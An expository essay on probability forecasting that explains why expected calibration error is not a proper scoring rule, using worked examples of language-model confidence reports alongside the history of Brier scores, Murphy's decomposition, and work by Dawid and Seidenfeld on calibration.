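# Why calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, and what optimizing it rewards

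## Probability reports, calibration error and scoring rules

A probability forecast gives a number between 0 and 1 for an event whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 40% chance that a tumour is malignant. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, and language models now give them for the correctness of their own answers when asked. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since a dry day is compatible with a 70% chance of rain. Evaluators therefore compute a summary over many forecasts.

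Evaluators commonly summarize probability forecasts in two ways. Calibration measures compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happen. Scoring rules penalize each forecast according to the outcome, and evaluators average the penalties. Papers often report both. A forecaster who knows only the overall frequency of the event can have a calibration error of zero, so a low calibration error is not a reliable sign of good forecasts, though readers easily take it as one.

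### Reports and calibration

The report, r, is the probability that a forecaster states for an event. For a language model, the event is usually that its answer is correct. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every r it reports, the event happens in a fraction r of the cases that receive that report. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) uses the example of a neural network for tumour diagnosis. If the network is calibrated, 40% of the tumours to which it assigns a 40% probability of malignancy are malignant.

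Calibration concerns the probability of the event given the report, not given everything the forecaster could see, such as the scan or the question. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, trace calibration's weakness as a standard of quality to this limitation. The network could ignore the scans, report the base rate (the clinic's overall share of malignant tumours) for every patient, and remain perfectly calibrated, even though its reports would be useless.

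Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the definition into a number. Take the gap between each report and the frequency behind it, drop the sign, and average the gaps, giving more weight to the reports that occur more often:

ECE = E |P(event given r) − r|

The University of Washington course note *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics* writes the same quantity as a sum over distinct reports, with each gap multiplied by the probability of that report. An ECE of 0 means perfect calibration, and an ECE of 0.05 means that reports differ from the corresponding frequencies by five percentage points on average. The sum is the population form of ECE, which takes the frequency for each report as given. On a finite test set, evaluators usually estimate ECE by sorting reports into bins.

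### Scoring rules and honest reports

A scoring rule is a function of one report and one outcome. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. The two rules that matter most here are

Brier score: (r − y)²

log loss: −ln r if y = 1, and −ln(1 − r) if y = 0

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. In machine learning, log loss is also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and most classifiers are trained on it. When a model reports a probability of 0.9 for its answer, its Brier score is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Its log loss is 0.105 nats for a right answer and 2.303 nats for a wrong one, where nats are the units used with natural logarithms.

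The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose worry was about incentives. A forecaster under evaluation may find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and may then announce something other than what he expects. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and looked for a score that gave no reason to do it. (His formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of the formula above.)

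What he wanted is now called propriety. Suppose the event has probability p. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected score than r = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. When p is the forecaster's own belief, reporting it honestly minimizes the score the forecaster expects. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to Good in 1952. They treat scores as rewards, so their signs are reversed.

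For the Brier score the proof takes two lines:

E[(r − y)²] = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (r − p)² depends on the report. It is zero at r = p and positive everywhere else, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Brier scoring rule is strictly proper scoring rule* proves this by setting a derivative to zero, but the version above also shows that a wrong report raises the expected score by the square of its distance from p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no report can remove it.

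Log loss is strictly proper too. Its expected value is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope in r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative below p and positive above it, so the minimum is at r = p. Reporting r instead of p raises the expected loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probability and the report, a measure of mismatch that grows without limit as r approaches 0 or 1, unless p equals that value.

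Strictly proper scoring rules agree on which report is best, but they can rank the other reports differently. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of Trinity College Dublin's. Under log loss, Trinity's forecasts scored 0.587 and the Korean agency's scored infinity, because at least one of them gave probability zero to an outcome that occurred.

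Some plausible scoring rules, such as absolute error, |r − y|, are not proper. A forecaster who believes the event has a 90% chance has an expected loss of 0.18 if they report 0.9, but only 0.10 if they report 1. Under absolute error, the best report is 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, a result that the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set as an exercise. Zero-one loss, which averages to the misclassification rate, is proper but not strictly proper. The loss is 1 when the report is on the wrong side of one half and 0 when it is on the right side. An honest report therefore always minimizes expected loss, but a forecaster who believes 0.9 does just as well by reporting 0.51.

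### Three reporters and 1,000 questions

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and is right on 90% of one half and 30% of the other. It can distinguish the two halves, but it cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones within either half. It is right on 600 questions overall, so the base rate is 0.6.

Suppose the model gives the same answers but reports its confidence in one of three ways. The informed reporter gives the actual probability that an answer is correct, 0.9 on the stronger half and 0.3 on the weaker. The overconfident reporter moves each of those reports 0.05 closer to certainty, to 0.95 and 0.25. The base-rate reporter reports 0.6 every time.

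| Reporter | Report, stronger half | Report, weaker half | ECE | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.468 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1525 | 0.482 |
| Base-rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

The overconfident reporter is off by 0.05 on each half, so its ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.25| = 0.05.

The informed reporter's Brier score is 0.150 per question. On the stronger half, the 450 right answers each add 0.01 to the total and the 50 wrong ones each add 0.81. On the weaker half, the 150 right answers each add 0.49 and the 350 wrong ones each add 0.09. The total is 4.5 + 40.5 + 73.5 + 31.5 = 150 over 1,000 questions.

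The base-rate reporter's log loss is simpler to compute because every report is 0.6. Each of the 600 right answers has a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.511, each of the 400 wrong ones has a loss of −ln 0.4 = 0.916, and the average is 0.673.

ECE gives the informed and the base-rate reporter the same perfect result and puts the overconfident reporter last. Both scoring rules put the overconfident reporter just behind the informed one and the base-rate reporter far behind both. The two-line proof explains the size of the difference. The overconfident reporter is 0.05 away from the true chance on every question, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the Brier score. The base-rate reporter is 0.3 away on every question and pays an extra 0.09, which is 36 times as much. (A decomposition that meteorologists worked out later splits the score into a part for calibration and a part for knowledge.)

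ECE misses those errors of 0.3 because it pools questions that received the same report, so the errors cancel. A report of 0.6 is 0.3 too low on the stronger half and 0.3 too high on the weaker half. Whether ECE counts a 0.6 on a hard question as an error therefore depends on which other questions also received a 0.6. This means ECE is not a scoring rule, because a scoring rule needs only one report and one outcome.

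ECE also lacks the property that makes strictly proper rules useful, which is that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. In its population form, the true probabilities do reach the minimum of zero, so an honest forecaster loses nothing, but other reports reach zero too, including the base rate. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) mean this failure of uniqueness when they repeat, in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, the criticism that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. They simulate 100,000 questions whose difficulty varies evenly from trivial to impossible, with ten answers to each. An estimator that always reported the average, 0.5, had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25. One that reported each question's actual chance of a right answer had an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17. The second estimator's true ECE is exactly zero and the 0.01 is an artefact of estimation,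 but on the printed figures it has a worse ECE than an estimator that gave no information about individual questions.

A Brier score does not show whether a report of 0.9 means 90%, which is a legitimate reason to measure calibration separately. The informed reporter scores 0.150 although nothing is wrong with its reports, because the questions are uncertain for it. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) states the problem formally. Honest reports always minimize the sum of a proper score over many forecasts, but that sum lacks completeness, the requirement that a calibrated forecaster's error should shrink towards zero.

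### When the number becomes a target or a ground for trust

An ECE of zero is an accurate but limited description of a finished forecaster, and it becomes hazardous as a target for optimization. Suppose a training procedure starts from the overconfident reporter and optimizes only ECE. It can reach zero by moving each report by 0.05, to 0.9 and 0.3, which slightly improves the Brier score from 0.1525 to 0.150. It can also reach zero by replacing both reports with 0.6, which worsens the Brier score to 0.240 and removes any indication of which half of the answers is less reliable. Because both changes lower ECE by the same amount, the objective does not favour the better one.

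Anyone who watches ECE during training faces the same ambiguity, whatever the training objective. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. ECE fell, but the model did not get better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that the model rarely tried more than a few confidence values and shifted probability among them until its average confidence matched its accuracy. The reward was a proper score, so the run is not evidence about what optimizing ECE does, but it does show that ECE can fall without the model getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

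A stated confidence is useful to a user when it helps them make decisions. If a user double-checks every answer with a report below 0.5, then with either the informed or the overconfident reporter they check 500 answers, catch 350 of the 400 errors and miss the other 50. With the base-rate reporter, they check nothing and miss all 400 errors. Cases like this underlie Ferrer and Ramos's argument that a somewhat miscalibrated system can be much more useful than a perfectly calibrated one that always outputs the base rate.

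Calibration does matter to some users. Someone who should act only on answers with at least a 92% chance of being right would be misled by a report of 0.95 if such answers are right only 90% of the time. A constant report of 0.6 would serve them better, because it would keep them from acting. But the overconfident reporter misleads only users whose threshold lies between 0.9 and 0.95 or between 0.25 and 0.3, while the base-rate reporter misleads everyone with a threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 about one half of the questions or the other. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the Brier score averages decision losses over all thresholds with equal weight. This is why it separates the two reporters so sharply.

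Public evaluations of language models can already lead readers into this confusion. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, ranks models by accuracy and also lists a calibration error computed from their stated confidence. This error uses the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, whereas ECE uses the mean. In September 2026 the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 percentage points. An error that large is a real fault, and users should not take the model's stated confidence at face value. But a model with the same accuracy could reduce its calibration error to nearly zero by stating 55% confidence on every question. It would also fit the page's description of a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is similar to its accuracy.

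In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that every benchmark should report a calibration score, because accuracy doesn't show whether to trust a given output. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time and prefer the one whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. That preference is sound, but calibration doesn't justify it, because a model with 90% accuracy that always reports 90% confidence meets their definition of calibration without distinguishing its errors from its correct answers. They acknowledge that predicting the overall accuracy can push ECE towards zero and that the Brier score is proper, so their proposal is much stronger if the score that benchmarks report is the Brier score.

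## 1950 to 1983: Forecasters separate calibration from knowledge

In 1950, Brier proposed a score and also compared the probabilities in a series of 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained. He found a relationship between the two and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. But he warned that even a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not establish how useful the forecasts are, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives each probability. He thought the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 and 1.

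A smaller example in the same paper shows why the match is not enough. A forecaster gave probabilities of rain for ten occasions, and it rained on three of them. His Brier score was 0.095 (0.19 in Brier's doubled units). A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would have done best to report 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.21. That constant report is perfectly calibrated on these ten occasions, but its score is more than twice as bad as the first forecaster's.

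Brier still saw some merit in the constant forecast. His score leads a forecaster with no skill to report the climatological probability (meteorologists' term for the base rate) rather than announce the most frequent outcome with certainty. Announcing "no rain" with certainty on all ten occasions would have scored 0.3.

### Whether a forecaster should hedge

Brier's worry about forecasters who play the system became a question of professional conduct. In *Playing the score*, Jolliffe quotes two statements from a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein. The first is that a meteorologist should not hedge and that the stated probabilities "should express his true beliefs". The second, which goes back to a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that a meteorologist whose forecasts are scored can, and should, be expected to hedge to get the best score.

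In everyday use, hedging means betting on both sides to limit a loss. In 1978, Murphy defined it more broadly to include every case in which a forecaster's forecast differs from their judgement. By that definition, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 but reports 1 to minimize expected absolute error is hedging, even though the forecast is more extreme than the belief.

Jolliffe reconciles the two statements by using only scores that make hedging pointless, as strictly proper scores do. This settles what an honest forecaster needs from a score, but it does not explain what a good score consists of, since two honest forecasters can have very different Brier scores.

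### Murphy's partition

Sanders split the Brier score into two parts in 1963, and Murphy split one of those parts again in 1973, according to *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020). Murphy's derivation was long and used quadratic equations and geometry. The two-line proof that the Brier score is strictly proper gives a shorter derivation.

Group the cases by report. For each report r, let f be the fraction of its cases in which the event happened, and let b be the base rate. Within one group, the average Brier score is (r − f)² + f(1 − f), which is the earlier formula with the observed frequency f in place of p. Averaging over all cases gives Sanders's two parts:

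Brier score = mean of (r − f)² + mean of f(1 − f)

The second part still mixes the difficulty of the questions with the forecaster's ability to sort them. To separate these, note that f averages to b over all cases, and that the mean of f² is therefore b² plus the variance of f around b. So

mean of f(1 − f) = b(1 − b) − mean of (f − b)²

and the whole score is

Brier score = mean of (r − f)² − mean of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

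= calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term measures how far each reported probability is from the frequency of the event when that probability was reported. Meteorologists call this term reliability, although a larger value is worse. Resolution measures how far those frequencies are from the base rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the forecaster cannot change it.

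The running example shows the terms at work. The last row adds a reporter who has the two halves the wrong way round.

| Reporter | Reports (stronger, weaker half) | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.9, 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.150 |
| Overconfident | 0.95, 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.1525 |
| Base-rate | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
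| Reversed | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.510 |

For the informed reporter, the frequencies 0.9 and 0.3 are each 0.3 away from the base rate of 0.6, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.150. For the base-rate reporter, the only frequency is 0.6, so the resolution is 0 and the score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.240. Both have a calibration term of zero, and their scores differ only because of resolution.

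The overconfident and reversed reporters have the same resolution as the informed one because resolution depends on how the reports group the questions, not on their numerical values. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. It has the maximum possible resolution and a calibration term of 1. Reversing its reports would make it a perfect forecaster.

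A forecaster therefore gets a better Brier score than one who always reports the base rate exactly when its resolution exceeds its calibration term. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot these two quantities against each other, with the best constant forecast at the origin. Brier scores from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. On a test where the model is right 95% of the time, the uncertainty term is 0.0475, so a reporter who always gives 0.95 scores far better than the informed reporter does here.

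The total can also obscure which term is at fault. A model that reports 0.6 on the stronger half and 0 on the weaker half has a Brier score of 0.240, the same as the base-rate reporter's. But its resolution and calibration terms are both 0.09, and they cancel in the total. Its reports contain the same information as the informed reporter's, but the probabilities are wrong. This is a good reason to publish the terms alongside the total.

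ECE uses the same gaps as the calibration term but averages their absolute values instead of their squares. Each is zero only when every gap is zero, but the calibration term gives large gaps more weight. A gap of 0.05 on every question gives an ECE of 0.05 and a calibration term of 0.0025. A gap of 0.5 on a tenth of the questions, with no gap on the rest, gives the same ECE but a calibration term ten times as large.

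Because of this difference, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) does not count ECE as a "proper calibration error", whereas *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) counts the squared version as one. The phrase means that the quantity is the calibration term of some proper score, not that it is a proper score itself, and a forecaster who always reports the base rate gets a perfect zero on it.

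### What an outsider can repair

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* expresses each term as a difference between two scores. The recalibrated forecast replaces each reported probability with the frequency of the event on the occasions when that probability was reported. The calibration term is the issued forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's, and resolution is the constant base-rate forecast's score minus the recalibrated forecast's. For the overconfident reporter, the calibration term is 0.1525 − 0.150 = 0.0025 and resolution is 0.240 − 0.150 = 0.09.

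Siegert applied the idea to 27 years of forecasts of average European summer temperature, using a score for whole probability distributions. The score is measured in kelvin, and lower is better. The issued forecasts scored 0.138, and recalibration improved this only to 0.136. Forecasting the historical distribution every year scored 0.22. Nearly all of the issued forecasts' advantage over the historical distribution therefore came from information about the particular summer.

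Two details qualify that result. Siegert had already removed an average warm bias of 0.64 kelvin, which would otherwise have counted against calibration. The temperatures also followed a trend, and a forecast based on the previous year's temperature scored 0.18. Measured against that forecast, the resolution falls from 0.079 to 0.043, so how much a forecaster seems to know depends on the baseline the evaluator chooses.

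Recalibration requires no knowledge of the weather, only a record of the forecaster's past reports and their outcomes. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, asked whether a listener with no meteorological information could outscore a forecaster using only the forecaster's predictions. The listener can, but only if the forecaster is miscalibrated. Replacing each report with the frequency at which the event occurred after that report removes the calibration penalty and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. If the rules allow only certain values, such as multiples of 0.1, the listener must use the best permitted one.

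So an outsider can correct poor calibration but not poor resolution. Someone who hears only 0.6 on all 1,000 questions cannot tell which half of the events are more likely, however long the record. This asymmetry is a strong argument against treating calibration as the main sign of a good forecaster. Foster and Hart (2022) draw the same conclusion in *Calibeating*, arguing that tests of expertise should use the Brier score because it measures how well a forecaster sorts cases as well as calibration.

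DeGroot and Fienberg also point out that averaging two calibrated forecasters can destroy calibration. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. One forecaster always knows whether the model's answer is right and reports 1 or 0, and the other always reports 0.6. Their average is 0.8 on every right answer and 0.3 on every wrong one. Averaging raises the ECE from zero to 0.24, but the averaged forecast has a Brier score of 0.06, a quarter of the score from always reporting 0.6. Someone who knew the record of past averages and outcomes could tell from the average whether each answer was right.

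### Comparing calibrated forecasters

Murphy's definition of resolution uses squared distances, and other scores measure spread differently. DeGroot and Fienberg wanted a way to compare forecasters that did not depend on the choice of score. They called it refinement, and its basic form applies to calibrated forecasters.

Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who saw only A's reports could imitate B, possibly by randomizing. Formally, there must be a rule h(y given x), the probability of announcing y after A reports x, under which the announced values occur as often as B's do and are still calibrated. In the running example, someone who hears the informed reporter say 0.9 or 0.3 can imitate the base-rate reporter by always announcing 0.6, but someone who hears only 0.6 cannot imitate the informed reporter.

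One calibrated forecaster is more refined than another if its reports are a more spread-out version of the other's with the same average. The least refined calibrated forecaster always reports the base rate, and the most refined reports only 0 and 1 and is always right.

Some pairs of forecasters cannot be ranked, because neither can imitate the other. Suppose a second model is also right on 60% of its questions. It reports 1 for a third of its answers, all of which are right, and 0.4 for the rest, each of which has a 40% chance of being right, so it is calibrated. Its highest report is higher than any the informed reporter gives, and its lowest is not as low as the informed reporter's, so neither can imitate the other. A user who will act only on answers with at least a 95% chance of being right can use some of the second model's answers but none of the informed reporter's. Only the informed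 reporter helps a user who wants to discard answers with less than a 35% chance.

Scoring rules can disagree about such a pair. The informed reporter has the better Brier score, 0.150 against 0.160, but the second model has the better log loss, 0.449 against 0.468. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that when one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, the more refined one gets the better expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule. Each such rule therefore extends refinement's partial order to a complete ranking, and the choice of rule matters only for pairs that refinement does not order.

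### From the Brier score to every proper score

The same report proves that every proper score for a yes-or-no event splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and it states that the same is true for events with more than two outcomes. Few atmospheric scientists seem to have known this result, and Bröcker came across it late in his own work. His *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives Murphy's three terms for every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes.

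His version needs two quantities. Let e(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p. Let d(r, p) be the extra expected score from reporting r instead. For a strictly proper score, d(r, p) is positive unless r = p. Then

expected score = e(b) − mean of d(b, f) + mean of d(r, f)

with uncertainty first, then resolution, then the calibration term. The derivation follows the same two steps as before. Within each group of equal reports, the expected score is e(f) + d(r, f) by definition. And since the base rate is the average of the frequencies, always reporting it has an expected score of e(b), which must equal the mean of e(f) plus the mean of d(b, f).

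For the Brier score, e(p) is p(1 − p) and d(r, p) is (r − p)², which gives Murphy's formula. For log loss, e(p) is the entropy of the event and d(r, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The overconfident reporter's log loss is then 0.673 − 0.205 + 0.014 = 0.482 nats, and the informed reporter's is 0.673 − 0.205 + 0 = 0.468 nats. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) use the two-term form for cross-entropy in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* to explain why calibrating a classifier can lower its loss.

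For every strictly proper score, d(r, f) is zero only at r = f, so the calibration term is zero for the same forecasts under all of them. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a related result for long sequences of forecasts: a calibrated forecaster's calibration errors converge to zero under all bounded proper scoring rules. Every strictly proper score also penalizes missing knowledge, because merging two reports that stand for different frequencies raises the score's expected value.

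### The best report depends on the other reports

Calibration error includes only one term of the partition. It also pools equal reports, such as the base-rate reporter's 0.6s, so the best report for one event can depend on the reports for other events.

Suppose a model has given ten answers, reporting a probability of 0.7 for each, and eight are right. It then gives an eleventh answer to which it assigns probability 0 of being right, so the honest report is 0. The first ten answers were right with frequency 0.8, which is 0.1 above the reported 0.7, and the eleventh has no gap. The ECE is 10/11 × 0.1 = 0.091.

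If the model also reports 0.7 for the eleventh answer, all eleven answers share one report. Eight of the eleven are right, a frequency of 0.727, so the ECE is 0.027. The false report cuts the calibration error by more than two thirds because the wrong answer offsets the earlier underconfidence. The Brier score, however, worsens from 0.155 to 0.199. In the partition, the false report improves the calibration term by 0.008 but loses 0.053 of resolution.

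The false report has a lower ECE only because of how the ten earlier answers turned out. If seven of them had been right, the honest report would have had an ECE of zero and the false report 0.064. With six right, the honest report would have had 0.091 and the false report 0.155. The model has the same information about the eleventh answer in all three cases, yet the report that minimizes ECE changes. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report for an event depends only on the probability of that event.

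The cause is that the earlier reports are already too low, not that the sample is small. With 1,000 answers at 0.7, of which 800 are right, and 100 more that the model can identify as wrong, the two ECE values are the same as before. If the model could revise the earlier reports to 0.8, it could report 0 for the other 100 and reach an ECE of zero without misreporting.

### Calibration error does not charge for withheld knowledge

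In the population, a forecaster who always reports the base rate has an ECE of zero, the same as one who reports honestly. On a finite test set, honest reports can score worse, as Hartline and colleagues show. Many other sets of reports also match the population ECE of honest reports.

An appendix to Bröcker's paper gives the general reason. A forecaster that reports the probability of the event given some information about the cases is always calibrated, however little information it uses. Among all cases with report r, the probability of the event is an average of probabilities that all equal r, so it is r. A forecaster can therefore sort questions by everything it knows, by half of what it knows or by nothing, and its calibration error is zero as long as it reports the right frequency for each group.

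*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) describes calibration as relative to an information level and notes that calibration diagnostics alone cannot detect what a forecaster lost when it compressed its evidence into a report. An evaluator who sees only a low ECE cannot tell whether the forecaster lacked the knowledge or withheld it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes that calibration is harder to achieve on more informative predictions, so withholding knowledge, if anything, makes a low ECE easier to achieve.

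"Calibration error rewards hedging" is too loose a summary. Suppose the informed reporter moves both of its reports the same fraction of the way towards the base rate.

| Reports (stronger, weaker half) | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.150 |
| 0.75, 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1725 |
| 0.61, 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.0841 | 0.09 | 0.2341 |
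| 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |

Moving the reports only halfway, to 0.75 and 0.45, raises ECE from 0 to 0.15. ECE compares each report with its own group's frequency as long as the two reports differ, and both are now off by 0.15. ECE keeps rising until the reports are almost equal. A last step of 0.01 then merges the groups and drops ECE from 0.29 to zero, while the Brier score barely changes.

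A forecaster can also withhold part of its knowledge without raising ECE if it pools questions instead of shading its reports. Suppose it picks 250 questions at random from each half, reports 0.6 on those 500, and reports 0.9 and 0.3 as before on the rest. Of the 500 pooled answers, 225 + 75 = 300 are right, or 60%, so ECE is still zero, but the Brier score has risen to 0.195. As the pooled share grows from none of the questions to all of them, the Brier score rises steadily from 0.150 to 0.240 while ECE stays at zero.

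A vague forecast can also be miscalibrated. The ECE of a constant report is its distance from the base rate, so in the running example, where the base rate is 0.6, reporting 0.5 on every question gives an ECE of 0.1, and reporting 0.9 gives 0.3. Berta and colleagues use the example of a city where it rains every other day, so a daily forecast of 50% is calibrated. In a city where it rains one day in ten, the same forecast has an ECE of 0.4.

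A constant report also becomes miscalibrated when the mix of questions changes. With 800 questions of the stronger kind and 200 of the weaker, the base rate is 0.78. A reporter who still gives 0.6 every time has an ECE of 0.18, while the informed reporter's 0.9 and 0.3 remain exactly right. Brier, discussing his ten rain forecasts, had noted that a forecaster does not know the observed frequency in advance and has to estimate it from climatological records. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant report of 0.2 would have missed the observed frequency by 0.1.

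## 1982 to 1998: Calibration is shown to be attainable without knowledge

Between 1982 and 1998, statisticians, philosophers and economists worked out why a long record of good calibration does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the world, even a frequency, at least when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. A constant forecast, by contrast, is calibrated only if it matches the base rate.

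### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, based on everything seen so far. An examiner selects some of the days and compares the fraction that were rainy with the average forecast for them. The examiner can use any selection rule, such as "days with a forecast near 0.3" or "days after rain", but must decide whether to include a day before seeing its outcome. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster is certain that the difference between the fraction and the average forecast will shrink to zero if the examiner keeps selecting days forever.

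The proof depends on the errors, y − r. Since r is the forecaster's own probability given the past, the forecaster expects each error to average zero, whatever came before. The errors therefore don't tend to build up in one direction. Each has a variance of at most 1/4, so the forecaster expects the average of n errors to have a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 selected days and 0.005 after 10,000.

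The theorem describes the forecaster's beliefs, not the actual weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and expects perfect calibration, but their forecasts will probably be wrong within days.

A forecaster whose model includes the process that generates the weather will be calibrated in fact, not just in expectation. But calibration does not show that the model is right. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster treats days as independent and, after k rainy days out of n, reports a (k + 1)/(n + 2) probability of rain. If rainy and dry days strictly alternate, this model is wrong, but the forecaster is still calibrated overall because the reports approach 0.5 and half the days are rainy. An examiner who selected only the days after rain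 would find reports near 0.5 and no rain.

Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature they think tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, but the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster knew the record so far when making each forecast, so they must regard the record as extraordinary bad luck and carry on. Dawid thought forecasters should instead treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, and correct or replace them when they fail, even though doing so is incoherent.

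Kadane replied that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with each other, and that no finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run. *The calibration question* takes a position between Dawid's and Kadane's, that a forecaster should weigh bad luck against inadequate knowledge as explanations for poor calibration. Dawid's advice to recalibrate is more practical. Kadane pointed out that no one could state in advance how every possible discovery would change their forecasts, so real forecasters never have the complete set of probabilities that the theorem assumes, and they lose little by recalibrating.

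### Seidenfeld's objection to scoring people by calibration

Teddy Seidenfeld's *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) argues that, in the long run, calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster's opinions to another's, because each is almost sure of being calibrated. In the short run, a calibration score is improper and encourages hedging. It gives forecasters an incentive to report the frequency in a large class of cases, which is easier to predict, instead of using all their evidence about the individual case.

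A small version of the running example shows how a model can lower its ECE by giving less informative reports. Suppose a model has answered ten questions, five from the stronger half and five from the weaker. Its information implies that exactly six answers are right, and that the stronger five are equally likely to include four right answers or five. Its honest reports are therefore 0.9 for each stronger answer and 0.3 for each weaker one. If all five stronger answers are right, the frequencies are 1.0 and 0.2, and if four are right, they are 0.8 and 0.4. Either way, honest reports have an ECE of exactly 0.1. Reporting 0.6 for all ten answers guarantees an ECE of zero but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.15 to 0.24.

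Dawid had noted that a forecaster might "cheat" in this way to a limited extent, but that the improvement might not hold for other selections of cases. An examiner who looked at the five stronger answers separately would find at least 80% of them right, although the model had reported 0.6 for each. But the examiner would have to know which answers to separate, and the model's reports omit that information.

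Seidenfeld also criticized surveys that measure a person's calibration to correct their later forecasts. He concluded that such surveys are useless unless the analyst accounts for how the questions are connected. For instance, if ten questions all depend on one fact, ten wrong answers given with 0.9 confidence are hardly more evidence of overconfidence than one.

Calibration had defenders, including van Fraassen, whose *Calibration* (1983) used it to justify personal probability in terms of frequencies. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and also 0.6 to no rain on the same days cannot be calibrated for both, whatever the weather, so calibration gives a reason for beliefs to obey the laws of probability. This does not answer Seidenfeld, who objected to using calibration to score people.

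### Why a forecaster has to randomize

Dawid ended his paper doubting that any coherent set of probabilities could guarantee its own calibration. Oakes (1985) proved that none can, using an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast x is 0.5 or less, the chance of rain is x + 0.5, and otherwise it is 1 − x. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.7, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it is given. The same example shows that no fixed rule for turning the past into a forecast can guarantee calibration.

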